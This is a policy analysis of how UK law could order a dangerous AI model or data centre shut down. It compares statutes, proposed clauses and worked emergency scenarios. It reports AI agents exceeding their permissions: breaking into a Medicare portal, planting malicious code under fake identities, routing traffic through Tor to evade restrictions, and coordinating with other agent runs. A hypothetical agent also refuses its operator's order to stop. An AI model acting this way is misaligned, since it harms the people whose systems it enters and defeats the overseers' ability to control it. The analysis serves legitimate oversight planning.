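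A judge would probably not accept that argument on its own. Terrorist attacks are also foreseeable, and the Act names terrorism. The question is whether these particular regulations are urgently needed, and that need can arise suddenly even if officials have discussed the danger for years.

Gove's reasoning is stronger when the danger builds slowly. If AISI reported every month that new models were getting closer to helping novices make biological weapons, ministers would have time to bring in a bill, and a court might well ask why they had waited until the Civil Contingencies Act was their only option. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days, partly because officials had already prepared draft legislation after Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu outbreak in 2016. Ministers have published no similar draft for AI.

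Part 2 is therefore best suited to the days between a sudden AI attack and the passing of a purpose-made Act. Government lawyers might still be reluctant to use it. In 2020, ministers thought the risk of losing in court was too high, even though the disease was already killing people and Parliament had specifically had disease in mind when it passed the Civil Contingencies Act. In an AI emergency, the government would have less certain evidence and an opponent with excellent lawyers. Unlike in 2020, it could argue that no other suitable law existed, but its lawyers might spend the first few hours debating whether that was enough.

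### Objections to the power

Civil liberties critics object that the Act gives ministers too much power on their own judgement. A minister decides whether there is an emergency, and can then ban public meetings, restrict travel, seize property and amend Acts of Parliament before any MP has voted. The harms that can count as an emergency include "damage to property", which could cover a riot as well as an earthquake. Even the House of Lords Constitution Committee, which would have liked ministers to consider using the Act in 2020, called the powers "extremely broad".

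AI gives these critics a new reason for concern. People use the models that ministers might shut down to write to their MPs, run newspapers and organise protests. A government that could shut down a dangerous model could also shut down one its opponents were using, and say the evidence of danger was too sensitive to publish.

Blick and Walker defend the Act because of its limits. Ministers get every power they could conceivably need, but for a short time and under the supervision of Parliament and the courts. They argue that the time limit is short "precisely to ensure sufficient accountability". Parliament obtained some of these safeguards by examining the draft bill, and they are much stronger than those in the laws ministers used for COVID-19. Regulations under the 1984 Act, for example, had no fixed time limit, and Parliament could not amend them.

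This largely addresses the fear of a permanent state of emergency, because a government would need both Houses to vote for each new set of regulations, and governments seldom have a majority in the Lords. It does less to limit what ministers could do in the first week. They could have a model destroyed on Tuesday, and a vote against the regulations the following Monday would not bring it back. Only a court could intervene sooner, if the company reached a judge in time.

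Others complain that the Act is too weak. Mason writes in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that Part 2 is "widely regarded as inadequate in case of war". Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that the Act was a product of the peace that followed the Cold War.

The public inquiry into the pandemic wanted the government to consider whether the Act could serve as an interim framework until Parliament passed a more specific law, and whether its tests and time limits needed adjusting. The government agreed in March 2026 to look at this. Longer time limits would make the Act more useful in a long crisis, but would weaken its defenders' best argument. The Cabinet Office asked for views between July and October and promised to respond within 12 weeks, by 27 December. The full review is due in Parliament by March 2027, and ministers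 would need another Act to change the safeguards.

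## Proposals for a purpose-made power to stop a model

Before an emergency begins, Parliament could create a power to stop a model, so that ministers would not have to stretch the Civil Contingencies Act to do it. Alex Sobel proposed such a power in the Commons in June 2026, and Lord Clement-Jones proposed another in the Lords in September. The campaign group ControlAI included two more in a draft bill. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a regulator that could pause or ban models. None had become law by December.

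### Sobel's last-resort clause

Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, told MPs on 2 June that Britain had to prepare for two types of national emergency, one concerning climate and nature and the other AI and data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). By the following day he had tabled new clause 12 to the cyber bill. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent sponsored it.

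The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations containing "last-resort powers". With these, a Secretary of State could order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), sets three conditions. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

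- something has compromised a computer system that the bill protects
- an AI system running in a data centre caused this or contributed to it
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk

A risk is catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Ministers could therefore have acted only after an AI system had interfered with another computer system. They could not have used the clause against a chatbot explaining how to make a pathogen, because the chatbot would not have compromised a computer. The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Read literally, this would have excluded a model that its developer was still testing in private, even if the model escaped and attacked a hospital.

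The clause was stronger on preparation. The regulations would have had to require data centre operators to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and rehearse shutdowns. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. An operator that neglected these duties would have committed a crime, and the minister could then have closed its premises or switched off its systems. The text does not expressly make it a crime to disobey the shutdown order itself, so the regulations would have needed to add that offence.

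MPs debated the clause on 16 June. Melanie Ward, the Labour MP for Cowdenbeath and Kirkcaldy, gave the fullest speech in favour of it (Hansard, 2026). "We must be able to switch off those systems if we need to," she said. She thought fitting the switches would cost very little compared with the losses from a major cyber-attack. She also said the clause provided for proportionality and any operator who received a direction could go straight to the High Court.

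The text gives operators less protection than that. It contains no explicit proportionality test, and it requires ministers to tell an operator about the High Court only when they have closed premises or switched off systems themselves. An operator that had only received an order would have had to seek judicial review in the ordinary way.

The Commons never voted on the clause. According to Valerie Vaz, MPs voted on three other amendments that day and then passed the bill without a further vote. The House has therefore not rejected a stop power, but only 12 MPs, including Sobel, signed the clause.

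ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the clause, said in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the clause could become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. That is a generous reading, because the word appears only in a list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament, and none of the powers depends on it.

### Clement-Jones's amendment in the Lords

Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer who had asked in January whether developers were getting a free pass, took up the idea when the bill reached the Lords. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported his proposal on 3 September. According to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, it would have let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and data centres if they threatened national security. He called it a "vital safety net" that could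 halt a "runaway system" before it damaged critical infrastructure.

A national security trigger covers different cases from Sobel's. A model that helps terrorists make a weapon threatens national security even if it never touches a protected computer. A medical model that gives thousands of patients the wrong dose without anyone noticing probably doesn't, though it might kill as many people.

Peers were examining the bill in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection defeats an amendment. The government could therefore block the amendment at that stage by opposing it, however many peers agreed with Clement-Jones.

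### ControlAI's draft bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel took up in September, is far more ambitious than his clause. It would criminalise intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligent AI in Britain, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The draft defines such AI as a system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

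No such system exists, so the bill also regulates the abilities that might lead to one. It names hacking, manipulating people into causing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models materially better at any of these. The bill would ban work on AI that carries out AI research largely by itself.

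The draft contains two powers to order a stop. Under one, the home secretary could give a suspension notice to anyone who had broken these rules or was likely to break them, provided that continuing the work created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice could stop a particular activity or the use of particular systems, equipment or computing power.

An emergency direction could do the same to a company that had obeyed every rule. The home secretary would need to reasonably believe that one of the four abilities had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to the UK's security, and that the direction was necessary. The direction would have to set out the evidence, and the home secretary would have to consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

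Inspectors could collect that evidence themselves. They could enter a company's premises, make it provide access to a model and test the model without letting the company watch or keep a record of the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass. The home secretary could also forbid a company from deleting data that investigators might need.

A court could order the destruction of a model and all its backups, but only after convicting somebody, beyond reasonable doubt, of developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI, or of the banned research. A minister's belief would be enough for a temporary stop. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act do not set separate standards for stopping and destroying a model, and Sobel's clause did not deal with destruction.

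The draft needs more work before it could become law. Its penalty for ignoring the precautions, for example, refers to the wrong subsection, which requires ministers to review their own risk assessment. Under the bill, a company also commits no offence for activities wholly abroad, so a laboratory in California could ignore an emergency direction about a model it trained and ran there.

### A regulator that could pause or ban models

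The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report has a separate section on the "power to stop", and lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as the seventh of the ten gaps it identifies. Unlike the other proposals, the committee's would have a regulator make the decision. Chris Bloore, one of the Labour sponsors of Sobel's clause, sits on the committee.

A power to "restrict" a model may prove more useful than a power to "halt" it. A regulator could withdraw a model from the public while letting the developer keep serving approved hospitals and banks, much as Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to Mythos. If officials can only switch a model off or leave it alone, they will tend to leave it alone until the danger is obvious.

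A regulator could hardly use the power unless the law also gave it the access to models and incident reports that the committee also recommends, because it would not know which model to stop. With the stop power alone, it would have to rely on newspapers, whistleblowers and whatever the model's developer chose to disclose.

### How the designs compare

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides | What they could stop |
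|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's clause | An AI system has helped to compromise a protected computer system, creating a catastrophic risk | A Secretary of State | A data centre, or an AI system running in one |
| Clement-Jones's amendment | A threat to national security | The government | Dangerous AI systems and data centres |
| ControlAI's suspension notice | A breach or likely breach of the bill, with a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | The home secretary | An activity, or the use of systems, equipment or computing power |
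| ControlAI's emergency direction | A dangerous ability at or near a level that threatens the UK's security | The home secretary | The same, plus any other necessary and proportionate step |
| The committee's proposal | An unacceptable risk, which the government has yet to define | A regulator | The deployment of a model |

The two fully drafted texts, Sobel's and ControlAI's, also differ in their safeguards.

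| | Sobel's clause | Suspension notice | Emergency direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest duration | No limit | Set in each notice, with no maximum | Six months, renewable any number of times |
| Parliament's role | A report within seven days and, if possible, a debate | None | A statement of reasons at each renewal |
| Challenge | High Court, after a forced closure or switch-off; otherwise judicial review | Judicial review | Judicial review |
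| Compensation | The High Court may order it | No provision | No provision |
| Penalty | A criminal offence for failing to prepare | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |

Neither draft gives Parliament a vote, whereas emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days. The Act therefore gives Parliament much more control than either draft would. Both drafts do set clearer limits than the Act on what can trigger the power, and people who want a purpose-made power often cite clearer limits as an advantage over general emergency law.

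### Waiting for harm or acting on ability

A drafter has to decide how early ministers should be able to use the power. Sobel's trigger is easier to defend in court, because a minister can point to a hospital or a power network that has already lost control of its computers. But an AI agent can do a lot of damage in the hours officials need to work out what is happening, and the trigger is useless against harm that happens all at once, such as the publication of a dangerous model.

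ControlAI's trigger would let ministers act earlier, but on weaker evidence. Testers can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but they can't easily say whether this amounts to "a material risk" to the country, because that depends on the developer's safeguards, who has access and how well the likely targets protect themselves. According to the committee, AI agents had already accessed government systems by November. A home secretary could therefore argue that several models on sale had passed the hacking threshold, which would let ministers use the power widely from its first day instead of only as a last resort.

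A narrower test could combine the two. Ministers might have to show both that a model had a dangerous ability and that an event such as a release, a theft or a failed safeguard was about to put that ability within reach of people who would misuse it. They could then act before anybody was hurt, but not merely because a model was very capable.

### Minister or regulator

A minister can act within hours, sees secret intelligence and must answer to Parliament for the result. But ministers also have to think about trade talks and the next election. The American government had shown that summer how much it cared about its AI companies, so a minister might, for reasons unrelated to safety, hesitate to shut down an American model.

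A regulator would be more consistent than ministers and would probably understand the evidence better. It might also be slower, and voters could not remove it if it mistakenly shut down many of the country's online services. The committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable. That would allow ministers to set the thresholds and a regulator to decide whether a particular model has crossed them.

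Banking law already divides an emergency power in roughly this way. Supervisors judge whether a bank is failing, and the Bank of England, after consulting the Treasury, can then take control of it. In March 2023 it used these powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC over a weekend. Parliament had written the rules years before and officials had practised, so nobody had to argue about who was in charge.

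ControlAI's draft would also let the home secretary pass the enforcement powers to a public authority while keeping the right to use them. AISI would be the obvious candidate, though the Tony Blair Institute has warned against making it a regulator.

### Model, service or data centre

A data centre is the easiest thing to stop because it has an address, an owner and a power supply, and an official can check from outside that it is off. Stopping it is also the least precise option, since the order affects everyone who uses the building. Sobel's clause would have let the minister choose between the data centre and the AI system, but would not have required the minister to try the narrower order first.

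An order against a service would require the developer to stop providing the model to customers. It could apply to a company abroad that sells in Britain, and the developer could keep the model intact and restore access after fixing the problem. It would not stop the developer's own staff or software agents from using the model, and that internal use would be the source of danger if the model had broken out of a test.

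If the power applied to the model itself, which sounds like the most precise option, the drafter would have to define what counts as the same model. Developers release frequent updates, and customers train their own versions for particular jobs. If an order named only one version, the developer could comply by replacing it with a nearly identical one. An order covering everything derived from the original might shut down a small company's harmless translation tool.

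ControlAI's draft largely avoids this problem by letting the home secretary stop an activity, such as training or running unsupervised agents. An order of this kind would apply whatever the company called its model, but compliance would be much harder to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a model or running agents.

### Time limits, appeals and compensation

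Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act last 30 days, while ControlAI's emergency direction could last six months. That is long enough for rivals to release a better model, so a developer might lose its customers even if it won its case. A short limit would protect companies against this, but it might force officials to allow a model back into use before anybody understood what had gone wrong. Sobel's clause tied the restart to completed repairs, which makes more technical sense, but without a final date a cautious official could keep asking for further repairs.

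Judicial review is a weak remedy for the company because it mainly tests whether the order was lawful, while a tribunal hearing an appeal on the merits decides whether the order was right. Clement-Jones proposed a merits appeal against penalties under the cyber bill's national security powers, following a recommendation by the Lords Constitution Committee. Under the amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the company would have had 28 days to appeal and would not have had to pay the penalty until the case ended. The tribunal could have heard secret evidence without the company present, while somebody else represented the company's interests.

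The same arrangement could work for a stop order, except that the order would have to stay in force during the appeal. A fine can wait until the appeal is decided, but a dangerous model would keep running if the order were delayed. The tribunal would therefore need to sit within days and include or hire people who understand the technology.

The prospect of compensation affects how companies behave before an emergency. When the government slaughters cattle to control foot-and-mouth disease, it pays the farmer, partly so that farmers report sick animals instead of hiding them. An AI developer that expects to lose everything after admitting a fault has a similar reason to keep quiet. ControlAI's draft deals with this differently, by requiring ministers to set up a scheme that reduces the liability of companies that report their own accidents.

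The developer may deserve little compensation if its own carelessness caused the danger, but other customers of a closed data centre have a much better claim. Sobel's clause allowed the High Court to order compensation. It required the minister to tell only the operator or provider about the right to apply, so the minister might not have had to tell a hospital trust that rented space on the servers.

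### The government's refusal

The Cabinet Office rejected the proposals in September, saying that such a power would not work. A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", as quoted by Slashdot.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch "will do little to protect you", because superintelligent systems built in America would overwhelm the country anyway. He does not support the government's general approach. He argues that the danger is too great for a national measure, which is a reason to seek an international agreement rather than to be complacent. If he is right, anything Britain does alone would help very little, including everything in the cyber bill.

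Both objections are convincing when the danger is a superintelligent system abroad. Sobel's clause covered a smaller danger, an AI system in a British data centre that was damaging British services. The Cabinet Office's answer does not deal with that case, since switching the system off would end at least that attack, even if copies kept running elsewhere.

The government also did not apply its reasoning to its own plans. In August ministers had asked for the power to ban a supplier's products from critical sectors. Banning a model from British power stations would not prevent its misuse elsewhere either, but ministers evidently thought the power stations were worth protecting.

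### What a British switch could achieve

British regulators have previously stopped a dangerous American product without waiting for Washington. On 12 March 2019, after two crashes, the Civil Aviation Authority banned the Boeing 737 MAX from British airspace while its American counterpart still considered the aircraft safe. The ban removed the risk of a crash in Britain, although Boeing could go on building the aircraft and airlines could fly it elsewhere. The American regulator grounded it the next day, under pressure from similar bans in China and Europe.

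A stop order would be harder to enforce against an AI model than against a type of aircraft. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft and know its type, while a criminal could reach a blocked model through a foreign connection. But most British hospitals, banks and councils would obey the law, and these are the organisations whose mistakes or hijacked systems would hurt the most people.

The power might also make developers more careful. Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023 led OpenAI to change its privacy controls within a month. A company that knew it could suddenly lose its British customers would have some reason to fix a fault before officials found it. But Britain is a modest share of the world market, so the threat would be stronger if other countries had the same power. Jonathan Reynolds's worry also applies, since a developer might respond by launching later in Britain.

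The best reason to create the power in advance is that ministers could act faster. Under the Civil Contingencies Act, they would first have to satisfy their lawyers that there was an emergency and that no other Act would do. With a purpose-made power, the data centre's engineers would already know how to shut down one AI system without cutting off the rest of the building, and how to confirm that a call on the secure line came from the government. Nearly all of this preparation would be useful even if ministers never gave an order, because operators also need to shut down safely after a fire or a cyber-attack.

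Sobel's clause would not have guaranteed that speed, because it provided only that regulations "may" create the power. A government that disliked the idea could have accepted the clause and then made no regulations. Parliament would have to write the power into the Act itself, or set a deadline for the regulations, to ensure that the power existed in an emergency.

A power to switch off models would also still leave Britain dependent on models that other governments can withdraw. ITPro's report on the Lords amendment argued that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology. If British hospitals came to depend on two or three American models, a minister might not dare to switch one off, even if the law clearly allowed it.

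### Shared data centres and surviving copies

Ministers who closed an Amazon or Microsoft data centre to stop an AI system might also find out only afterwards which public services had been running there. In the June debate the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, said that the two companies held 70% to 80% of the public cloud market between them, according to the transcript at Westminster Brief. She had spent seven years asking how much the government depended on them and had learned that nobody kept track.

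Those services could fail badly. Another MP told the House that cyber-attacks had caused the NHS to lose more than 11,000 appointments and procedures in the previous year. A shutdown order would be lawful and perhaps orderly, but patients would still have their operations cancelled if hospitals couldn't open their records. Cloud companies can move some customers to other data centres, but this takes time, and an AI system might move with them.

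A shutdown also leaves copies of the model elsewhere, because developers keep backups, run the same model in several countries and often supply it through more than one cloud company. If thieves have taken the model's parameters, a British order would restrict legitimate users but not the thieves. The order might still be worth giving, because a large model needs expensive hardware and the thieves may take days or weeks to get it working. Officials could use that time to warn hospitals and repair the weaknesses that the model exploits.

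The switch would attract attackers. One MP in the same debate warned that Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark contained kill switches that could have stopped whole transport networks. Sobel's clause would have put shutdown equipment and a line to the government into Britain's AI data centres. A hostile state able to imitate the minister's order could turn them all off at once. Operators could reduce this risk by requiring two people on site to confirm every order, though this would delay a shutdown by a few minutes.

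Even a genuine order could be a mistake. AISI might misread a test, or blame a model for an attack that a human hacker carried out with it. Ministers would then shut down the wrong model, its customers would lose money, patients might die if hospitals relied on it, and the real attacker would carry on. Ministers would also find it much harder to persuade anyone next time.

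## A worked emergency: who could order what, and when

Ministers can't stop an AI agent until somebody tells them what it is doing, and in 2026 that could take months. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and turned to the portal after failing to get private data from another Australian health agency.

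OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency responsible for Australia's Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, found out nine days after the email and three months after the break-in. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but his own government was responsible for the last nine days.

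AISI was much quicker to stop its own agents in July, because it controlled the machines they ran on. It was testing how well several models could hack, and had given them open internet access. Some of them began acting against real people and organisations on 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to win over the person who checked it. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Staff had taken up to three days to notice the problem because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

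The models have improved since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest practice network without human help, after testers had disabled the models' safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

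### How far the government has prepared

In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated the government's preparations for loss of control. Narayan replied in March by describing AISI's research, but named no mechanism. Ministers funded an incident response centre in June, but in October Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking "the first steps" towards a plan for AI agents that cause serious harm. Officials from AISI, the NCSC and the culture department were working on the plan. The Cabinet Office conceded in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

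Lord Vallance's new AI Taskforce and the new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham chairs, could settle policy in advance, but the government has not said that either would run an emergency. That would probably fall to COBR, the crisis meetings named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. By convention, the department responsible for the affected service leads the response, so an attack on both payments and hospitals would involve at least the Treasury and the health department. The NCSC would handle the technical side. The prime minister would need to put one minister in charge within the hour.

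The National Audit Office found that when the WannaCry ransomware hit the NHS in May 2017, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, because the NHS had not rehearsed for a national cyber-attack. The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December 2026, may settle who would lead in an AI emergency.

### The hypothetical

This emergency is invented. On a Tuesday morning in December 2026, before the cyber bill is in force, an AI agent built to find and repair software faults starts changing passwords and deleting settings in systems it has no permission to enter. By 8 a.m. card payments are failing across the Midlands and the north of England, and staff at 30 hospitals can't open patients' records. The agent's operator has told it to stop, but it hasn't.

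Hospital and payment staff would notice first and would probably suspect a bad update or criminal hackers. A payment company normally has four hours to tell the Financial Conduct Authority about a major incident, and a hospital trust has 72 hours to notify its regulator, but both would call the NCSC much sooner. The operator may be the only one who knows an AI agent is involved, and no law specifically requires it to report an agent that acts against its instructions. Officials might not be sure for days whether AI was involved. After the recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham could say only that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

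Ministers and regulators can still give orders in the first hour, because some powers apply to the affected organisations. Under the Banking Act 2009, the Bank of England can direct the main payment systems to take specific steps, such as cutting off a supplier. The National Health Service Act 2006 lets the health secretary direct NHS bodies in England in an emergency, for example to disconnect a compromised link and work on paper. These directions work wherever the agent is running, and would probably protect more patients that morning than any attempt to reach the agent.

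### The agent is in a British data centre

In this version, a British software contractor runs the agent on machines it rents near Slough. Breese reported Narayan's argument that Britain lacks the data centres to build superintelligence. The argument doesn't rule out this scenario, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

| When | What officials can ask for | Binding order | Who must obey, and what happens if they refuse | Where the law runs out |
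|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The contractor stops the agent, or the data centre isolates its machines | Directions to payment systems and the NHS | The Bank can fine a payment system; a court can enforce a direction to the NHS | No minister can yet compel the contractor or the data centre |
| First day | The agent's logs, and an engineer to explain them | Injunction, health and safety notice, section 132 order or emergency regulations | The contractor, the data centre or its network provider; fines or prison, depending on the order | Nobody has tested these powers on an AI agent |
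| First week | A search for copies | Emergency regulations covering other data centres | Any site in the UK; officials can switch off machines themselves | The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them |
| Day 30 | Repairs before any restart | The health and safety notice | The contractor; up to two years in prison | Ministers may have no grounds for new regulations |

Most likely, the contractor would ring the data centre, and engineers there would disconnect the machines before any minister had signed anything. The law matters if either of them hesitates. The contractor might fear that stopping the agent halfway through a change would leave hospital databases in a worse state, and the data centre might fear being sued for breach of contract. A letter from a minister would not protect the data centre from that claim, but a binding order probably would.

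A judge might be the quickest person to issue an order. A hospital trust could ask the High Court for an injunction ordering the contractor to stop interfering with the trust's computers, and a duty judge can grant one by telephone at night. The trust would need lawyers who knew which company to name.

An inspector could also serve a health and safety notice. For a company that works from an office, the inspector is normally an environmental health officer from the local council. Inspectors can demand documents and bring an authorised expert, so an AISI scientist could enter the contractor's premises and read the agent's logs.

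By the evening, ministers could have emergency regulations that named the agent and let officials switch it off. The conditions for making them are easier to meet here than in almost any other AI emergency, because the agent is already disrupting health services and the supply of money in several regions. Officials should store the agent offline instead of deleting it, because investigators will need it.

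The regulations would expire on day 30. If the agent is off and the hospitals have recovered by then, there is no longer an emergency to justify new regulations, and the contractor could argue that it was free to restart the agent. But the health and safety notice stays in force until the contractor deals with the danger or a tribunal cancels it, so the council's officer could control the agent for longer than the prime minister could.

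### The agent is on an American company's servers

If the operator is instead an American developer, and the agent is an internal research system in Virginia, the company may not know what its agent is doing. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only when it reviewed old runs, so the NCSC might have to trace the traffic and persuade the company that the agent belongs to it. AISI's scientists, who work with the leading developers' engineers, could probably reach the right person faster than a minister.

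| When | What officials can ask for | Binding order | Who must obey, and what happens if they refuse | Where the law runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | The company finds and stops the agent | Directions to payment systems and the NHS | British bodies only, as before | No British order can physically reach the servers |
| First day | American police preserve the logs; Washington leans on the company | Emergency regulations making internet providers block the agent's addresses | British providers; small fines, or an injunction | The agent can return from other addresses |
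| First week | The company sends engineers and shares its findings | Orders to the company's British subsidiary and customers | Both; small fines, or contempt of court if a judge has ordered it | The subsidiary may not control the servers |
| Day 30 | A full account and compensation | A damages claim, or new sanctions regulations | The company, through its British assets and customers | American courts won't collect a British fine |

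Most companies would stop the agent as soon as they understood the problem, if only because the public would soon know whose agent had shut down 30 hospitals. It would be harder if the company denied responsibility or wanted to study the agent before turning it off.

Parliament can make it a crime for someone in Virginia to leave the agent running, but British police cannot arrest anyone there, and American courts will not enforce the order. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1825, "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." However, American state courts often enforce foreign judgments that award compensation in private claims, so the hospitals might recover their losses, but only long after the emergency.

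If the company has a British subsidiary, ministers could give the subsidiary orders under the emergency regulations, and a judge could punish it for defying an injunction. But the subsidiary is legally a separate company, and its staff may be researchers and salespeople who cannot stop anything in Virginia. Officials could seize its computers without affecting the agent. An order to the subsidiary is most useful for getting information, or for finding an employee who knows whom to contact in California.

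Blocking the agent would also be hard. Cutting British users off from the company's chatbot would not stop the attack, because the agent is attacking hospitals from outside. Internet providers would have to block the traffic coming in. One of the agents in AISI's July tests used Tor to get round some of the restrictions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent that did the same here could evade a list of blocked addresses in minutes. Hospitals could refuse all traffic from abroad for a few hours, but they would lose any service they buy from foreign suppliers.

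Ministers could forbid British customers to use or pay for the company's models. This would put pressure on the company but would not affect the agent, and hospitals and banks that rely on the models would lose them during the emergency. A ban makes sense only as a threat, or when the company has plainly refused to help.

The remaining authority is the US government, which restricted Fable and Mythos in June. A peer told the Lords on 16 June that it had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

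American officials can therefore act fast, but might lack the right power for this emergency. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order most likely rested on an export control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. An American company running its own agent in Virginia is not obviously exporting anything, so Washington might have to use another law or phone the chief executive.

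The US government would also act for its own reasons. When peers asked about the June order, the British minister could say only that the government was "in touch with the US Government" and monitoring the situation. Repeating that order in this emergency would do harm, because it would take the models away from the British engineers using them to repair the hospitals' systems, and it might leave the internal agent running.

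British police have one dependable channel: the 24-hour contact points that the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention requires its members, including both countries, to maintain. Through them, Britain can ask for data to be preserved before anyone deletes it. The request would not stop the agent, but without the logs investigators may never establish what it did.

### Copies of an open-weight model are running in many places

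In the last version, somebody built the agent on an open-weight model and then lost control of it. Copies are running on rented and hijacked machines in a dozen countries, including Britain. Nobody can send instructions to all of them, and the developer that published the model cannot recall it.

In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents, in separate runs, found and used what it had left, though nobody had told the agents to cooperate. If copies of an agent shared their progress in this way, they could continue an attack after officials had shut down the machine that started it.

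| When | What officials can ask for | Binding order | Who must obey, and what happens if they refuse | Where the law runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Foreign cyber agencies and cloud companies look for copies | Directions to payment systems and the NHS | British bodies only, as before | Nobody knows how many copies there are, or who runs them |
| First day | Cloud companies abroad close the accounts involved | Emergency regulations making British hosts find and isolate copies | Hosting companies in the UK; officials can do it themselves | Copies abroad keep attacking |
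| First week | Other governments give matching orders | A ban on running or sharing the model in the UK | Everyone in the UK; up to three months in prison | Officials can't find every private copy |
| Day 30 | Long-term help with repairs | A new set of regulations | The same people | The new orders reach no further than the old ones |

Cloud companies are the most useful organisations to contact. A capable model needs powerful processors, and a few large firms rent out many of them and have staff who can look for suspicious activity across several countries at once. Their contracts already let them close an abusive customer's account, so they don't need a British order to act in Singapore or Brazil. In July, GitHub similarly helped AISI remove what the agents had left on its site.

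The developer could also help, since its engineers may know which prompts confuse the model or what its traffic looks like. If the developer is Chinese, ministers would have to ask through diplomats and might wait some time for a reply.

Emergency regulations could make British hosts search for copies, but a blanket ban on the model would also stop universities and businesses from using it harmlessly, and some of them might be using it to defend themselves. Ministers would do better to order hosts to isolate machines that show signs of the attack, and to ban the model only if its ordinary users were unknowingly spreading the agent.

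Narayan said in October that openly distributed models make it "impossible to be an isolated island", and this case supports his point. The attack would probably still be going on at day 30, so ministers would have better grounds for new regulations than they would after switching off a single agent near Slough, but the regulations would achieve less. Britain would depend mainly on repairing its own systems. The government has made some progress on this, though fixing a known weakness would still take longer than the first week of this emergency. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that, according to Narayan, a central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

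A technical fix might work faster than any legal order. WannaCry spread across the world in hours, and a British researcher largely halted it the same day by registering a web address he found in its code. An AI agent may be harder to stop that way, because it can switch methods when one fails.

### Common errors

Officials may wait until they are certain that AI is responsible, even though they don't need to know this before disconnecting a hospital from a suspicious supplier, which takes minutes to reverse. The Bank of England and the health secretary don't need to know it before giving their directions, and ministers don't need to know it before making emergency regulations. Lawyers should start drafting in the first hour, while investigators are still working out the cause.

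Ministers may also choose a power that sounds relevant but doesn't apply. The Energy Act doesn't fit this attack, which poses no threat to electricity supplies. Nor does the National Security and Investment Act, since nobody has bought anything, or the Online Safety Act, since the agent isn't a social network or a search engine. An official who spends the first afternoon on one of these Acts loses time better spent on the injunction or the health and safety notice.

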